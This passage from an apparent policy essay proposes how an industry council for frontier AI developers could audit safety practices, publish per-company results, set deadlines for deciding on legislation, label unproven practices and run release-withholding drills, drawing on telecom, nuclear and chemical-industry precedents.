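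Outside auditing has wide support. The Accord calls for outside auditors, and the planned standards authority would accredit them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie companies' funding commitments to multi-year access, including access to models that a company uses internally but has not released. At present, a developer usually grants access one release at a time and can withhold it from an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

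Most of these plans are weaker on what happens after inspectors find a problem. Under the Accord, the process ends with the company's board, even if the board does nothing. INPO could also take a problem to the board, but everyone involved knew that the federal regulator might close the plant. An AI council could require inspectors to tell a named government agency about any serious problem that a company had not fixed within, say, 60 days.

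Companies will object that their staff will tell inspectors less if the answers can reach the government. They are probably right, and this is the strongest argument against the rule. The delay is meant to reduce the problem by letting a company that repairs the fault keep the matter private. Some loss of candour also seems acceptable, because inspectors who cannot act on what they hear are of limited use to anyone outside the company.

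Inspection would also be expensive, because few people can test frontier models well and companies compete to hire them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service and proper careers in evaluation, but that would take years. Until then, a council would do better to inspect a few critical practices thoroughly than to check a long list superficially.

### Results for each company

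The telecom councils pooled their survey answers. An AI council could instead publish a short entry for each company on each critical practice, showing whether the company follows it, uses an alternative, declines it, or considers it inapplicable, and why. These entries would reveal important gaps that a single percentage can hide.

The council should not publish the practices on its list that protect model weights, because thieves would read them too. It could send those entries to the government and publish only the date of the last inspection.

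A company might claim to follow every practice, as Responsible Care's members could, or press the council to write practices that are easy to follow. Inspectors could check a sample of the claims, and giving outsiders votes would make it harder for companies to weaken the practices. A more serious objection to publicity is that private comparison worked well at INPO, where publicity might have made plants less open. But chief executives who compete for the same customers are less likely to press one another to improve, and more likely to use what they learn to compete. For AI, the pressure will probably have to come from customers, investors and officials.

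No current plan clearly includes a list like this. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings based on model evaluations, which would not necessarily show which practices a company follows. The standards authority's work on existing promises could produce such a list if its founders agreed to publish the results.

### A date for deciding whether to legislate

The FCC usually considered making a practice compulsory only after a disaster. The Accord's text defers that question without setting a date. Whenever an AI council adopts a critical practice, it could ask the government to set a deadline, perhaps two years later, by which officials must publish a decision to make the practice law, leave it voluntary or drop it.

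Google has proposed something close to this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan in which developers would submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participation would be voluntary at first, then required for selling a model in the US once the process had been shown to work. That wording doesn't specify who decides whether it works, and a company that benefits from delay can keep asking for another year of evidence. Setting a date for the requirement to begin would at least make officials explain any delay.

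The date could make drafting worse, because AI companies that fear regulation would have a reason to keep practices vague. The same fear was part of why members of the 2005 telecom groups lost interest. An immature test could also become law and then stay in force. The option to leave a practice voluntary addresses that problem better than it addresses vague drafting.

ARI (2026), a policy group, wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards now. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that without enforceable common standards, some companies will cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences. Minimum standards make sense for practices already supported by good evidence, such as protecting model weights, while a review date makes more sense for practices without such evidence.

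A review also needs someone with the power to act on it. The FCC could make a rule under existing law, at least for 911. The White House task force apparently has no power to make binding rules, so its review could lead only to a recommendation to Congress or to an agency with that power. But the task force could name the first practices and dates without a new law, before its 120-day window closes.

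### Practices without proof

ATIS requires practices to be proven in use. The same rule in an AI council would exclude commitments meant for the worst cases. The council could instead include them, labeled as unproven, if each entry gave the reasons for the practice and the evidence that would change its status.

Nguyen and colleagues want something similar for test results. They want a standards body to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, and to certify a company's continuing processes rather than a single model at a single time. Labeling practices just as openly would take little work beyond keeping the labels current, but a company could use the word "unproven" as an easy excuse to skip a practice. A managing director choosing between an expensive precaution and a release date may not read past that word. Labels can also become permanent. The Forum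 has called many of its briefs "preliminary", and nothing obliges it ever to remove the label or withdraw the advice.

Each label should therefore expire after a year or two, when the council would have to upgrade the practice, withdraw it or explain what evidence is still missing. The council should also grade a practice's importance separately from the evidence that it works, so that it can rate a practice as both critical and unproven.

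Developers could produce evidence for some of these practices by holding drills. To test the promise to hold back a dangerous model, an inspector could give the company a realistic but invented test result above its threshold a week before a planned release. The inspector would record who heard about the result, who had the authority to stop the release and how long the process took. The drill could show whether the company had a working way to keep its promise, much as a monthly test shows whether a generator starts. It could not show that executives would keep the promise in a real case, because they would know that no money was at stake in the drill.
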